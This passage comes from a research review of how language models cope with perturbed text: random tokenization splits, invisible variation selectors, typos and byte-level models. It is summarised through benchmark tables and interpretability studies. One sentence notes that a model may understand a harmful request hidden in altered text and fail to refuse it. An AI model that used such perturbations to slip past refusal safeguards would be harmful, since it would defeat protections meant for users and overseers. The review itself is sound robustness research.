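These are substantial losses on text that has not changed. Random splits are longer than canonical ones, so the researchers repeated one benchmark, a set of multiple-choice science questions, with splits within 5% of the usual length. They concluded that the performance gap largely persisted. With splits up to 5% longer than usual, scores fell by an average of about 3 points over 24 languages in their figures, from almost nothing in English to 8 points in Hungarian. Fully random splits lowered Qwen3-8B's score on the same benchmark by 6.5 points, more than twice as much. This difference doesn't prove that length caused the losses, because a split of nearly the usual length also moves fewer boundaries.

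### Many pieces or little data

The losses were larger in languages whose words the tokenizer cuts into more pieces. These languages also tend to have less training data, and Ghosh and Jyothi say they did not separate the two factors.

The effects of tokenization and training-data exposure are hard to separate because byte-pair encoding merges the most frequent strings first. The number of pieces in a word therefore roughly reflects how rare the word was in the tokenizer's training text. The problem remains within a single language. The model was more likely to fail under random splits on English questions with more fragmented words, but it had probably also seen those words less often.

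The researchers left several languages out of their main analysis because Qwen's tokenizer already splits them almost into single characters, while Gemma's keeps longer pieces. They reported scores on the science questions for seven of these languages, including Bengali, Tamil and Telugu. Switching to single characters lowered Qwen3-8B's score by about 4 points on average and Gemma-3-12B's by about 13. If a shortage of data alone made a language fragile, Qwen's score should also have fallen sharply, unless Qwen was trained on far more text in these languages than Gemma. The better explanation is that a model does worse when text is split very differently from how it was split in training. However, Qwen started lower, at 48% against Gemma's 54%, so its score had less room to fall.

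The Llama and Qwen tokenizers cut text about equally finely, averaging 1.8 and 1.9 tokens per word across five languages. Altıntaş and colleagues trained otherwise identical models with each tokenizer, and both lost 26% of their accuracy on a benchmark of altered questions. Yet in Ghosh and Jyothi's tests, the finished Llama-3.1-8B lost twice as much as Qwen3-8B. The benchmarks differ, but the gap suggests that something in the training made Llama more fragile.

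### Models that read bytes

If unstable token boundaries are the main problem, a model without them should be much more robust. ByT5, which Google released in 2021, reads raw bytes. Its developers compared it with mT5, a model of the same size with an ordinary tokenizer, on judging whether one sentence follows from another. In one condition, only the test contained noise, and in the other, the final training for the task also contained the same kind of noise. The figures show how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost from its score on clean text, which was 81.1 for mT5 and 79.7 for ByT5.

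| Noise | mT5, test only | ByT5, test only | mT5, also in training | ByT5, also in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped characters | 18.3 | 11.4 | 10.2 | 8.2 |
| Repeated characters | 12.3 | 5.9 | 8.5 | 4.1 |
| Spaced-out capitals | 34.4 | 24.4 | 32.0 | 8.7 |
| All capitals | 8.1 | 1.7 | 7.0 | 1.5 |
| Random capitals | 19.2 | 5.9 | 25.7 | 1.5 |

ByT5 lost less than mT5 in every case. The row for spaced-out capitals is the most relevant to invisible characters, because this noise also inserts an extra character between every pair of letters. ByT5 lost 24 points when such text appeared only in the test. Training on the noise cut that loss to under 9 points, while mT5 still lost 32 after the same training. Here the model needed both byte input, which made the pattern learnable, and training on the noise.

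Newer studies find a smaller advantage. *TokSuite*, by Altıntaş and colleagues, includes a one-billion-parameter model that reads text as bytes, as ByT5 does. Across all the alterations in the benchmark, it lost 22% of its accuracy, compared with an average of 24% for the 14 models. Every model trained on the same number of tokens, and a byte-level model uses more tokens per sentence, so it had trained on less text than the others. However, four models trained on equal amounts of text showed the same pattern of robustness.

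Thirteen of the 14 models lost between 22% and 27%. The other lost 17%. It used TokenMonster, a tokenizer designed to split a word the same way whether or not it has a capital letter or a space before it. The researchers suspect that this consistency helped, which would support the tokenization view. But that model also had the lowest accuracy on unaltered questions.

The averages hide large differences between kinds of alteration. The table gives relative losses in percent, and a negative figure means the model improved. Styled letters, such as circled letters, look unusual to readers but are still readable.

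| Tokenizer | Homoglyphs, English | Zero-width characters, Farsi | Zero-width characters, Chinese | Styled letters, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByT5 (bytes) | 6 | 32 | −11 | 53 |
| mBERT | 8 | 9 | 0 | 61 |
| XGLM | 3 | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| Average of all 14 | 11 | 24 | −1 | 53 |

The byte-level model did better than average on homoglyphs, worse on zero-width characters in Farsi, and no better on styled letters. The models with the lowest losses on the Farsi and styled-letter tests were mBERT, whose tokenizer removes or converts zero-width characters, and XGLM, whose tokenizer also turns styled letters into plain ones. Normalization thus reduced losses more than switching to bytes did. Each language has only 40 underlying questions, so the smaller differences mean little, and the improvement in Chinese is probably due to chance.

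Smaller tokens have a clearer advantage on visible typos. *KOMBO* (2026) raised the rate of typos in Korean text to as much as 40%. The performance of models that read characters, or the individual letters that make up a Korean syllable, declined gradually, while models with larger tokens were highly vulnerable.

In *Going Deeper With Memories*, Khadangi (2026) tested five byte-level designs of about 100 million parameters on the same kinds of noise as ByT5. The results provide little evidence about tokenization because the study did not include a model with an ordinary tokenizer for comparison. The models also scored only 29% to 30% on clean text in a four-choice test, where guessing would give 25%.

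### What remains when the boundaries are gone

Inserting a zero-width joiner after the "t" and the "h" in "the" changes its bytes, in hexadecimal, from 74 68 65 to 74 E2 80 8D 68 E2 80 8D 65. A byte-level model has no [the] token for this change to break up, and it still receives the three letters in the right order. But six of the nine bytes are now inserted ones, and "t" and "h" are four positions apart instead of one. With a four-byte variation selector after each letter, 12 of the 15 bytes would be inserted. To read the word in either case, the model must have learned to skip the inserted bytes.

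Switching to bytes doesn't remove the other classes of imperceptible change either. A model that reads bytes doesn't regroup the letters around a change, but it still receives the look-alike, shuffled or surplus letters.

Some newer byte-level models may also reintroduce part of the regrouping. The Byte Latent Transformer, one of the designs Khadangi compared, saves computation by grouping bytes into patches, and it starts a new patch where the next byte is hard to predict. An invisible character inside an English word is hard to predict, so it would presumably shift the patch boundaries.

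Belinkov and Bisk's tests provide another, older counterexample. The translation systems that did so badly on typos included character-level ones, which had no multi-letter tokens to break.

### The reply from the exposure side

A defender of the exposure hypothesis can accept most of this evidence. Suppose, as a rough approximation, that the loss in performance equals s × d, where d is the size of the disturbance in the model's input and s is the loss per unit of disturbance. The tokenizer largely sets d. Training determines s, which is low if the model has learned to ignore the disturbance. Even a change that breaks every word would do little harm if s were low enough.

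The best support comes from experiments that keep the tokenizer and change the training. Tao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on two tasks, using either clean text or text with some characters replaced. The first task was judging whether a film review is positive. With 30% of characters replaced, the model trained on clean text scored 55% and the one trained on noisy text scored 74%. Both scored 91% on clean reviews. The second task was sorting news by topic, where training on noisy text raised accuracy by only 5 points under the same noise and lowered it by 4 points on clean text.

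They also trained several language models further on noisy text. Before this training, replacing 10% of characters shifted the models' predictions by 0.30 on a scale with a maximum of 0.69. Afterwards the shift was 0.17, the same as deleting 10% of words had caused in the original models. Further training on text with deleted words reduced the effect of character noise just as much. Robustness to one kind of noise may have transferred to the other, but the comparison was with models that had received no further training, so extra training on clean text might have produced some of the reduction.

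Ghosh and Jyothi obtained a less favourable result. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,116 English science questions, showing it up to 30 different splits of each. Accuracy under random splits rose from 71.8% to 74.8%, averaged over all the languages. But accuracy under the canonical split also rose, from 78.3% to 81.8%, so the relative loss from random splits stayed at about 8.6%. Training on the canonical split repeated 30 times produced most of the same gain. This was light training on a small set, so more training might have reduced the loss.

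The two sides disagree mainly about how far training can lower s while d stays large. The mT5 result suggests that an ordinary tokenizer can make some patterns very hard to learn, at least for a model of that size. The results for invisible characters seem to favour the exposure side. In Zhuo and colleagues' tests, the added selectors reduced Qwen3-30B's performance far more than the broken words did.

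## The view that capable models can read text they never saw

According to the capability hypothesis, a strong enough model can read perturbed text by using general skills, such as knowing how words are spelled, using context and spotting patterns, even if its training data contained nothing similar. If so, robustness should increase with general ability when exposure is held constant, and it should extend to kinds of text that are new to the model.

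Few developers publish their training data, so it is hard to be sure that a given kind of text is new to a model. Arithmetic problems with a random variation selector after every character are one of the safer choices, because few of the selectors have any ordinary use.

### Arithmetic problems full of selectors

The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from the GSM8K tests by Zhuo and colleagues. DeepSeek-Reasoner solved 70.6% of the problems with three selectors per character, when three quarters of the characters were noise. Each answer is a whole number that the model has to work out, so guessing would score close to zero. The table compares DeepSeek-Reasoner with other models, some in a thinking mode, where they reason at length before answering.

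| Model | Clean | 1 selector per character | 2 selectors | 3 selectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4 | 88.5 | 80.0 | 70.6 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3 | 82.2 | 61.0 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 96.4 | 79.8 | 52.2 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, no thinking | 94.8 | 66.3 | 34.3 | 19.9 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 95.6 | 57.5 | 7.0 | 2.2 |

The researchers used the DeepSeek models and Qwen3-235B through their developers' online services, which could have removed stray characters before the model received them. But the scores fell with each added selector, and they would have stayed level if a filter had removed the selectors.

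Larger models did better within each family, and this was also true when the researchers split the text into single letters and added no noise. Qwen3-32B fell from 95.6% to 93.0%, while Qwen3-1.7B fell from 85.3% to 58.6%. Models in one family usually have similar training data, so exposure alone does not easily explain the difference. But a larger model may learn more from the same few examples, in which case both exposure and capability would matter.

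General ability is a poorer explanation for the differences between families. Llama3.1-70B, Qwen3-30B without thinking and DeepSeek-Reasoner all solve about 94% of the clean problems, but with one selector per character they solve 10%, 43% and 89% respectively. GSM8K is too easy to separate strong models, so the researchers' harder test of 100 programming problems from the Chinese contest site Luogu is more informative. On clean text, DeepSeek-Chat scored 51.5, slightly below Qwen3-235B (55.7) and Qwen3-30B (53.2) in thinking mode. With one selector per character, DeepSeek-Chat still scored 49.0, while the two Qwen models dropped to 23.0 and 17.2. Something other than problem-solving ability must make DeepSeek's models more robust, which could be their training data, their tokenizer or their greater size.

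*Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, a 2026 revision of the study, adds tests with typos and shuffled letters. Many models still did notably well when nearly every word had its letters shuffled, which made the text almost unreadable to people.

### What makes the noise harder to ignore

The variety of the inserted characters made a large difference. Qwen3-30B scored 67.1% when every inserted selector was the same and 2.2% when Zhuo and colleagues drew from all 256. They do not state how many selectors per character these two figures refer to. It was probably three, because 2.2% matches the three-selector score in the table. (The results carry the label "no-thinking", but the score in that mode was 2.6%.)

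Most of the selectors are about equally rare, so exposure to the individual characters can hardly explain such a gap, unless the single selector was the common one used with emoji. More likely, a model can tell from the problem itself that a single repeated character is noise, which is much harder with 256 different ones.

Irregular spacing had a less consistent effect. With thinking turned off, Qwen3-30B scored 43.4% with exactly one selector after each character and 25.8% when the number varied randomly between zero and two. Varying the number between one and three did not lower the score compared with using exactly two (5.5% against 4.7%), but both scores were near zero.

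The researchers also tested visible characters. Asterisks did about as much damage as selectors drawn from the full set, although asterisks are far more common in training data. So familiarity with a character does not by itself make it easy to ignore. Familiarity may even make it harder to ignore, since an asterisk often has a meaning in arithmetic problems.

Inserting one capital "A" after every character was worse still and left Qwen3-30B at 3.2%, lower than when the researchers inserted two after each. They traced this to the tokenizer, which often merged the inserted letter with its neighbours. When they forced the tokenizer to keep every character separate, the anomaly disappeared. This part of the result supports the tokenization view.

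### Cleaning the text before answering

A model's score on perturbed text also depends on how it goes about answering. In one test, Zhuo and colleagues told the models that the problem contained meaningless invisible characters and asked them to remove these first. In another, they included one worked example in which the answer began with a clean copy of the problem. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with one selector per character. Qwen3-30B is again in non-thinking mode.

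| Model | No instruction | Instruction to clean | One worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 43.4 | 66.0 | 78.8 |
| Llama3.1-70B | 10.0 | 16.2 | 50.8 |

Llama's parameters were the same in all three conditions, so its training allowed it to do better than its 10% result. Without help, the model wrote out a clean version of the problem in only 5% of its answers. After the worked example, it always did so, and about half of these versions were correct.

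This fits poorly with a simple exposure account, in which training data alone determines how well a model reads. A defender could reply that the worked example is itself a little exposure, paired with the correct output, as the supervision claim requires. The example also helped much less against heavier noise. With two selectors per character, it raised Qwen3-30B from 4.7% to 20.8% and Llama from 1.1% to 3.3%.

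Zhuo and colleagues conclude that the model mostly recovers the meaning as it processes the input and then writes the clean version from that. The models did not seem to follow a mechanical rule such as "copy every second character". They wrote "the" as one ordinary token, even when the worked example spelled out its answer letter by letter. A mechanical rule should also work equally well on long and short texts, but when the researchers put an irrelevant story about an arcade game before each problem, Qwen3-30B's score with one selector per character fell from 43.4% to 5.2% for the longest story. On clean text, the same story lowered its score by less than one point.

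### Familiar words in unfamiliar pieces

Non-canonical tokenization tests the same ability without foreign characters. Zheng and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks, splitting the text into tokens either at random or character by character. The table gives the average share of its normal score that each model kept.

| Model | Random split | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
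| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The models rank in the same order on normally split text, which the researchers take as a sign that stronger models are more robust. Three models are too few to show this, since they also differ in training data and tokenizer. The averages also hide some severe failures. On a set of easy science questions, splitting the text into single characters lowered Qwen's score by 3.6 points and OLMo's by 49. Ghosh and Jyothi found that losses also tend to be greater in languages other than English.

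Some unusual splits improved performance. Splitting the input into single characters raised Llama's accuracy at counting letters in a word from 66.5% to 73.5%, and at choosing the right description of a piece of code from 68.6% to 82.9%. The largest gain came in adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers. Llama's tokenizer groups digits from the left, so 1000000 becomes [100, 000, 0]. Grouping them from the right, as [1, 000, 000], raised accuracy from 36.5% to 70.2%.

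If a model could read only the splits it was trained on, new splits should never help. But the split that helped with arithmetic may not have been new to Llama. Numbers written with commas, such as 1,000,000, already group digits from the right, so Llama's training data probably contained this grouping many times.

### Why base models answer in misspelled text

All these scores come from instruction-tuned models. When Zheng and colleagues gave base models from the OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 families questions split into single characters, the answers were mostly gibberish. At best, 32% of the words were among the 10,000 most common in English. One question came from a user who liked to host guests and wanted a recipe. The answer began "I aam glade tio hear" and went on, just as badly spelled, about having guests at home, so the model had evidently recovered part of the question's meaning.

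Two further tests compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. In the first, the model had to repeat an oddly split word and correct any typos. The base model succeeded 90.8% of the time and the instruction-tuned one 92.0%, so they recognised the words about equally well. In the second, the model had to pick the misspelled word from a pair in which one word was misspelled but split normally and the other was spelled correctly but split unusually. The base model chose correctly 48.2% of the time and the instruction-tuned one 55.8%, where guessing would give 50%.

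The researchers conclude from these tests that both versions process an unusual split as a misspelling, but that only the base model then imitates it. The first test is good evidence that the base model understands the words. The second is weaker, because a model that was bad at finding misspellings would also score about 50%.

The improvement comes mainly from the first stage of post-training, in which a model trains on instructions paired with good answers. To find out which part of this stage matters, the researchers trained a small base model, Llama-3.2-1B, in several ways and measured the share of common English words in its answers.

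| Training | Common words in the answers |
|---|---|
| Instructions and answers, with markers between them | 79% |
| The same, without the markers | 7% |
| Answers cut in two, with markers between the halves | 18% |

Plain "Question" and "Answer" labels worked as well as the special markers. The model therefore needed examples in which one text replies to another, and a clear sign of where the reply begins. All these examples used the standard tokenizer, so the model did not need training on unusual splits.

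For the exposure hypothesis, this means that misspelled training text can teach a model to imitate typos as well as tolerate them. A base model trained on many pages full of typos may understand them better but look less robust in a test that scores only the quality of its continuations. The same could happen with invisible characters. Instruction tuning can suppress the imitation, but a model that answers fluently may still understand a harmful request in altered text and fail to refuse it.

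### How a model rebuilds words from pieces

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers (32 in Llama2-7B), and each layer updates the token's vector, called its hidden state. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) split words that are normally one token, for example "cats" into [ca, ts]. They compared the hidden state of the last piece with the input embeddings of the whole vocabulary. By the middle of the model, the closest match was the original word in over 80% of cases. When they introduced a typo instead, the figure was about 40%.

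Models seem to rebuild a split word in two steps. In the first two or three layers, attention, which moves information between tokens, combines the word's earlier pieces with its last piece. Feedforward layers, which process each token separately, then add something close to the vector of the whole word. When the researchers cancelled these additions for words such as "eating", split into [eat, ing], the share of words that the model rebuilt fell from 85% to 18%. Cancelling the same number of other additions had little effect.

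The model also uses the rebuilt word when it answers. Kaplan and colleagues split country names in two and asked the model for the capitals, and it answered 88% correctly. Accuracy was 74% when they cancelled random additions and 41% when they cancelled the whole-word additions.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, extended this to text split into single characters. They counted a normal token as recovered if it was among the five closest matches to the hidden state of any character in the text. At the best layer, three models recovered between 51% and 97% of the tokens, depending on the model and benchmark. Accuracy dropped substantially when the researchers removed the recovered words from the hidden states from an early layer onwards, but changed little when they did so only in later layers. Blocking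 attention between the letters of the same word in the first five layers reduced recovery.

However, models that recover more tokens are not always more robust. On the easy science questions, Qwen2.5-7B recovered at most 54% of the tokens and lost 2.3 points, while Llama-3.2-3B recovered 70% and lost 35.8. Within a family, the larger models recovered words in earlier layers and were more robust. Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters lost 24.5, 6.7 and 2.3 points, respectively. Yang and colleagues could not explain the differences between families.

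The mechanism has limits even on ordinary text. Kaplan and colleagues took words that the tokenizer always splits, placed the hidden state of each word's last piece in a new prompt, and asked the model to repeat the word. For 22.6% of the words, the model failed no matter which layer the hidden state came from.

Neither study inserted invisible characters. The closest evidence comes from Zhuo and colleagues, who put three selectors after each character in a text and found that some attention heads in Qwen3-14B attended mostly to the real characters. In another test, on a single problem, Qwen3-30B's hidden states moved further from those for clean text as the noisy problem went on, which fits the model's poor results on long inputs.

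### Neurons and attention heads that respond to typos

Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, looked for the parts of a model that deal with typos. The task was to name a word from its definition, such as "cygnet" from "a young swan". They added a stray letter or digit to an important word in the definition. Since a typo also changes how a word splits, they made a third version with no typo but the same number of tokens. Each neuron, a single unit in a feedforward layer, received the score

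Δ = s(typo) − max(s(clean), s(split)),

where s is the neuron's average activation on that version of the text. A high score means that the neuron responds to the typo itself and not merely to the extra tokens. The researchers called the top 0.5% "typo neurons".

All the models had many typo neurons in their middle layers, which combine information from the wider context. Gemma 2 also had many in its early layers, and Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 had many in their late layers. The attention heads that responded most to typos spread their attention more widely across text with typos than across clean text.

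Switching off the typo neurons in the smallest Gemma 2 model lowered its accuracy on definitions with typos from 86% to 73%, but it also lowered accuracy on clean definitions from 100% to 84%. In the two larger models, accuracy fell by 3 or 4 points with typos and by 4 to 7 points without. Switching off random neurons changed little. The results for attention heads were less clear, because in the larger models removing random heads did more harm than removing typo heads.

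The neurons that respond to typos also help with ordinary reading, so these models do not seem to have a separate part for correcting typos. This is what one would expect if reading damaged text were a by-product of reading well. But Tsuji and colleagues point out that their method cannot distinguish neurons that repair typos from neurons that typos merely disrupt.

### The reply that such text is not really new

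A defender of the exposure hypothesis can object that "never saw" is too strong. Web text is full of typos, words spelled out letter by letter and words broken at the end of a line. Tokenizers also split rare words into pieces, so training constantly requires a model to combine pieces into words. Training may even include some unusual splits. Zheng and colleagues note that DeepSeek-V3's developers randomly split some tokens that contain several punctuation marks.

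Research on spelling gives this view some support. Itzhak and Levy (2021) found in *Models In a Spelling Bee* that the embeddings of RoBERTa and GPT-2 contain enough information to spell up to a third of the vocabulary correctly, although training never pairs tokens directly with their letters.

Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, suggest how a model could learn this. In GPT's tokenizer, "dictionary" is one token after a space but becomes [d, ictionary] without the space. The plural becomes [d, iction, aries] and the misspelling "dicionary" becomes [d, icion, ary]. They estimated from a sixth of the Pile, a large text collection, that a long word like this would occur in over 200 different splits, counting its inflected forms and misspellings. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) similarly reports that variants of "strawberry" involve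 22 distinct tokens in GPT-4's tokenizer. A model could learn each connection between these splits separately, but if it learns how its tokens are spelled, it can connect all of them and also read splits that never occurred in training.

Kaushal and Mahowald tested part of this idea by training simple word embeddings on text in which they split some words into tokens at random. They then measured how well a classifier could tell from a token's embedding whether the token contained a given letter. The score rose from 63.2 with standard splits to 66.0 when 5% of words were split randomly, then fell to 62.3 at 50%. Random embeddings scored about 47. The effect is small, and these embeddings are much simpler than a language model.

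Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, altered the training text of a small GPT-style model and used a similar test, on which guessing scores 50%.

| Training text | Standard tokenizer | One token per word |
|---|---|---|
| Normal web text | 66.7% | 61.2% |
| Each token's spelling replaced by a fixed random string | 53.8% | 50.0% |
| Every letter replaced at random | 58.2% | 50.0% |

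The second row keeps the grammar and meaning of the text but removes the connection between meaning and spelling, such as the "-ly" at the end of many adverbs. Most of the model's knowledge of letters disappeared with it. That knowledge evidently came from regularities in the training text, which supports the indirect-exposure reply. However, the model learned something about letters even with one token per word, when its training included hardly any word fragments, so practice with fragments is not the only source. Sato and Sasano say they could not rule out word lists in the data as another source. They also tested what the embeddings contain, not whether the model can read altered text.

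The reply works less well for the selectors. Web text includes words with a separator between the letters, such as "t-h-e" or "t h e", and a model could learn from these to skip every second character. The separator is usually the same throughout and easy to recognise, which might explain why Qwen3-30B performed so much better with one repeated selector than with 256. It explains less well how DeepSeek-Reasoner could solve 70.6% of problems with three random selectors after every character.

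### Telling indirect exposure from capability

Most of these results fit both explanations, because the most capable models also tend to have the largest training sets, which contain the most typos and fragments. Comparing model sizes within one family does not distinguish between them either, since a larger model may learn more from the same indirect exposure.

Better evidence would come from two models that do equally well on clean text, one trained on ordinary web text and the other on the same text without typos, spelled-out words or broken words. Both should read perturbed text about equally well if general capability is enough, but the second should do much worse if reading such text depends on indirect exposure. Word fragments are hard to remove because any ordinary tokenizer creates them from rare words. Sato and Sasano avoided this by giving every word its own token, but a model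 trained that way has no tokens for single letters and could not take the letter-by-letter test.

Researchers could also test a perturbation that doesn't closely resemble anything in ordinary text, such as inserting vocabulary tokens that the developer reserved but never used in training. If a model read such text well at the first attempt, that would be strong evidence for capability. The test would be fair only if defenders of the exposure hypothesis said beforehand which ordinary text they regard as similar. Otherwise they could always find something distantly similar in a corpus of trillions of tokens.

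## Whether models with broader training data are more robust

Much of the evidence cited for the exposure hypothesis comes from comparing finished models. Researchers find that one model's performance drops less than another's on text with typos, note that its developer trained it on more or broader text, and attribute the difference to the data. These comparisons are easy to run because the models already exist, and several more appeared in 2026.

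None of these studies measures exposure or diversity directly. They use the total amount of training text as a stand-in, or a general description such as "web data". A larger collection usually contains more typos, but a developer who doubles the collection and filters it more strictly may end up with fewer. Most of the studies test visible typos, so they are indirect evidence about invisible characters.

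### Typos from Wikipedia's edit history

Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025), in *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, collected real typos by comparing successive versions of Wikipedia articles and keeping pairs of words that differed by one edit. They fine-tuned nine multilingual models on clean text and tested them on clean and misspelled text in up to six languages. The three tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another (inference), finding the names of people, places and organisations, and sorting requests to a voice assistant. The last task was so easy that misspellings lowered every model's score by less than a point.

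The table gives six of the nine models. Scores are out of 100, and losses are in points.

| Model | Inference, clean | Inference, loss | Names, clean | Names, loss | Average loss, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mT5-13B | 87.3 | 4.4 | 45.2 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| mT5-3B | 86.0 | 5.1 | 48.8 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| XLM-R | 79.9 | 6.1 | 88.2 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| mBERT | 77.1 | 6.5 | 90.2 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Falcon-7B | 87.0 | 5.7 | 50.7 | 4.7 | 3.7 |
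| BLOOM-7B | 85.1 | 5.4 | 58.1 | 8.3 | 4.3 |

The mT5 models lost the least performance, and the researchers' main hypothesis is that their training data explains this. They count 2,733 billion English tokens for mT5, 750 billion for Falcon and 112 billion for BLOOM. But Falcon and BLOOM had more data than mBERT and XLM-R and still lost more, so the researchers add a second explanation. Falcon and BLOOM learned to predict the next token, while mBERT and XLM-R learned to fill in missing words from the text on both sides, which may be better suited to finding names.

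The data explanation is weaker than the figure of 2,733 billion suggests, because that is the size of the collection, and mT5 trained on only about a trillion tokens in all. The study reports an English share of 5.67%, so mT5 trained on roughly 57 billion English tokens, about half as many as BLOOM.

Much of mT5's lead also comes from the names task, where it scored poorly even on clean text. mT5-13B lost half as many points as mBERT, but its clean score was also half as high, so both lost 4.3% of their clean scores. For this task, the researchers simulated keyboard errors rather than using typos from Wikipedia, because Wikipedia's edit history contains few misspelled names.

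On the inference task, which did use Wikipedia typos, mT5 had almost no advantage over models with similar scores on clean text. Falcon and BLOOM were each tested in only four languages. mT5-3B lost 5.5 points in Falcon's four languages, where Falcon lost 5.7, and 5.3 points in BLOOM's four, where BLOOM lost 5.4.

Size had a clearer effect. The mT5 models share a tokenizer and a training collection, and their losses on English inference fell from 10.2 points at 580 million parameters to 8.4, 7.0 and finally 5.3 at 13 billion. The smallest model, with 300 million parameters, lost 8.1 points, but its clean score was more than ten points below that of the next size up. (The paper calls this model the most vulnerable of the five, although its own averages over all tasks rank it second best.)

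The most useful comparison for judging the effect of broader data is between mBERT and XLM-R, both small models that learned by filling in missing words. mBERT was trained on Wikipedia, and XLM-R on 2.5 terabytes of filtered web pages. XLM-R's average loss was only 0.3 points smaller, which suggests that exposure to messy web text doesn't help much. This is also weak evidence, because the models' tokenizers differ and Wikipedia has uncorrected typos too.

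### Whether larger models lose less

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, tested newer models on a wider range of tasks. They built a program that imitates how people mistype on the keyboards of 12 languages, and used it to add typos to tests of inference, reading, general knowledge, arithmetic and translation. The 18 models came from three families, each in three sizes, with a base and an instruction-tuned version of each size.

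The table shows how much the instruction-tuned models' scores fell when there was one typo for every ten words. The percentages are relative losses from the study, and the points in brackets are calculated from its scores.

| Family (billions of parameters) | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (1, 4, 12) | 9.9% (2.4) | 5.7% (2.9) | 3.7% (2.3) |
| OLMo 2 (1, 7, 13) | 9.5% (1.7) | 7.9% (2.5) | 4.3% (1.7) |
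| Qwen3 (1.7, 4, 8) | 5.7% (1.7) | 8.2% (4.0) | 5.7% (2.9) |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that larger models are somewhat more robust, at least in the Gemma and OLMo families. However, the large Gemma model lost about as many points as the small one. Its relative loss is lower mainly because its clean score is more than twice as high.

Models in the same family can differ in training data as well as size. Google trained the three Gemma models on about 2, 4 and 12 trillion tokens, so the largest had six times as much data as the smallest. The OLMo models had nearly equal amounts (about 4, 4 and 5 trillion), and their relative loss still fell by more than half.

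The choice of measure can reverse a trend. Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, tested 11 models on 384 multiple-choice questions in Japanese. Japanese writers usually type the sound of a word in Latin letters, and software converts it to Japanese script, so one wrong key can turn a word into nonsense. The table shows the effect of wrong keys on three models from the Sarashina family. The last two columns are calculated from the study's scores, and the last one adjusts for the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

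| Parameters | Clean | With typos | Loss as a share of the score | Loss as a share of the margin over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 35.2% | 33.1% | 6% | 21% |
| 1 billion | 43.8% | 40.6% | 7% | 17% |
| 3 billion | 69.8% | 63.8% | 9% | 13% |

The largest model is the most fragile by the usual relative measure but the most robust by the last measure. The last measure is fairer for multiple-choice questions, because the accuracy of a model that mostly guesses can't fall much. But the small model's loss is only about eight questions, so neither trend is well established.

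Other results on size are mixed. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) counts how often typos change a model's answer, which avoids part of the problem with clean scores. With typos in 20% of characters, answers changed in 16.0% of cases for a model with 0.8 billion parameters and 6.0% for one with 9 billion. Sarabamoun (2025), in *Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Models*, found no steady relation between size and robustness across seven open models and could only guess which differences in training mattered.

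Kodavali and Singh (2026), in *LANTERN*, also found no consistent effect of size in models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. One of the weakest results came from Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, which lost 10.6% on a general-knowledge test with typos. Kodavali and Singh suspect that its training on synthetic text and filtered web pages gave it little exposure to noise, which is close to the exposure hypothesis. Phi models are well suited to testing this explanation because their training text is unusually clean. But Kodavali and Singh did not test it, and they saw a similar decline in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was trained on much more ordinary web text.

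### What instruction tuning changes

Zhao and colleagues also compared each base model with its instruction-tuned version. The tuned versions scored higher on clean text, but typos often lowered their scores at least as much as the base models' scores. On arithmetic problems, the tuned Gemma models' scores fell from about 48% to 33% at a typo rate of 40%. This seems to contradict Zheng and colleagues, who found that robustness to non-canonical tokenization comes from instruction tuning.

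Both results can be true because the tests measured different things. Zheng and colleagues judged free-form answers, and base models did badly because they imitated apparent misspellings. In the typo benchmark, most answers were a label, an option or a number, and three solved examples showed the model what to produce, so base models had little opportunity to lose marks by imitating typos.

Unlike an unusual split of the text into tokens, a typo can also remove information that a fluent answer can't restore. Tuned models also start from higher scores, so their scores can fall further.

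Kodavali and Singh report that instruction-tuned models are more resilient than base models, but they tested this by changing the instructions themselves, for example by asking for four answers instead of two. Instruction tuning teaches models to follow instructions, so the result has little bearing on typos.

Adding solved examples to the prompt did not make up for the typos either. Zhao and colleagues tested prompts with zero to five examples. Gemma and Qwen improved up to three examples, but the gap between clean and misspelled questions hardly changed. The worked example that helped so much in the tests by Zhuo and colleagues differed in showing the model how to clean the text before answering.

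### Familiar typos and familiar languages

Zhao and colleagues tested a single model, the instruction-tuned Gemma-3-4B, on different inputs, so differences between models could not affect the comparison. They used their keyboard typos, the Wikipedia typos and random edits not based on the keyboard layout. In most languages, people had judged the keyboard typos more natural than the random edits. The table shows the percentage of arithmetic problems the model solved, averaged over four languages.

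| Typo rate | Random edits | Keyboard typos | Wikipedia typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46.9 | 53.8 | 53.3 |
| 40% | 26.0 | 42.7 | 36.2 |
| 70% | 12.0 | 38.8 | 16.4 |

They suggest that realistic typos do less harm "possibly" because similar ones appeared in the pre-training data. The arithmetic scores are consistent with this explanation, but the keyboard generator also doesn't change numbers or number words. If the other methods altered words such as "three", some problems would have become unsolvable whatever the model's training data.

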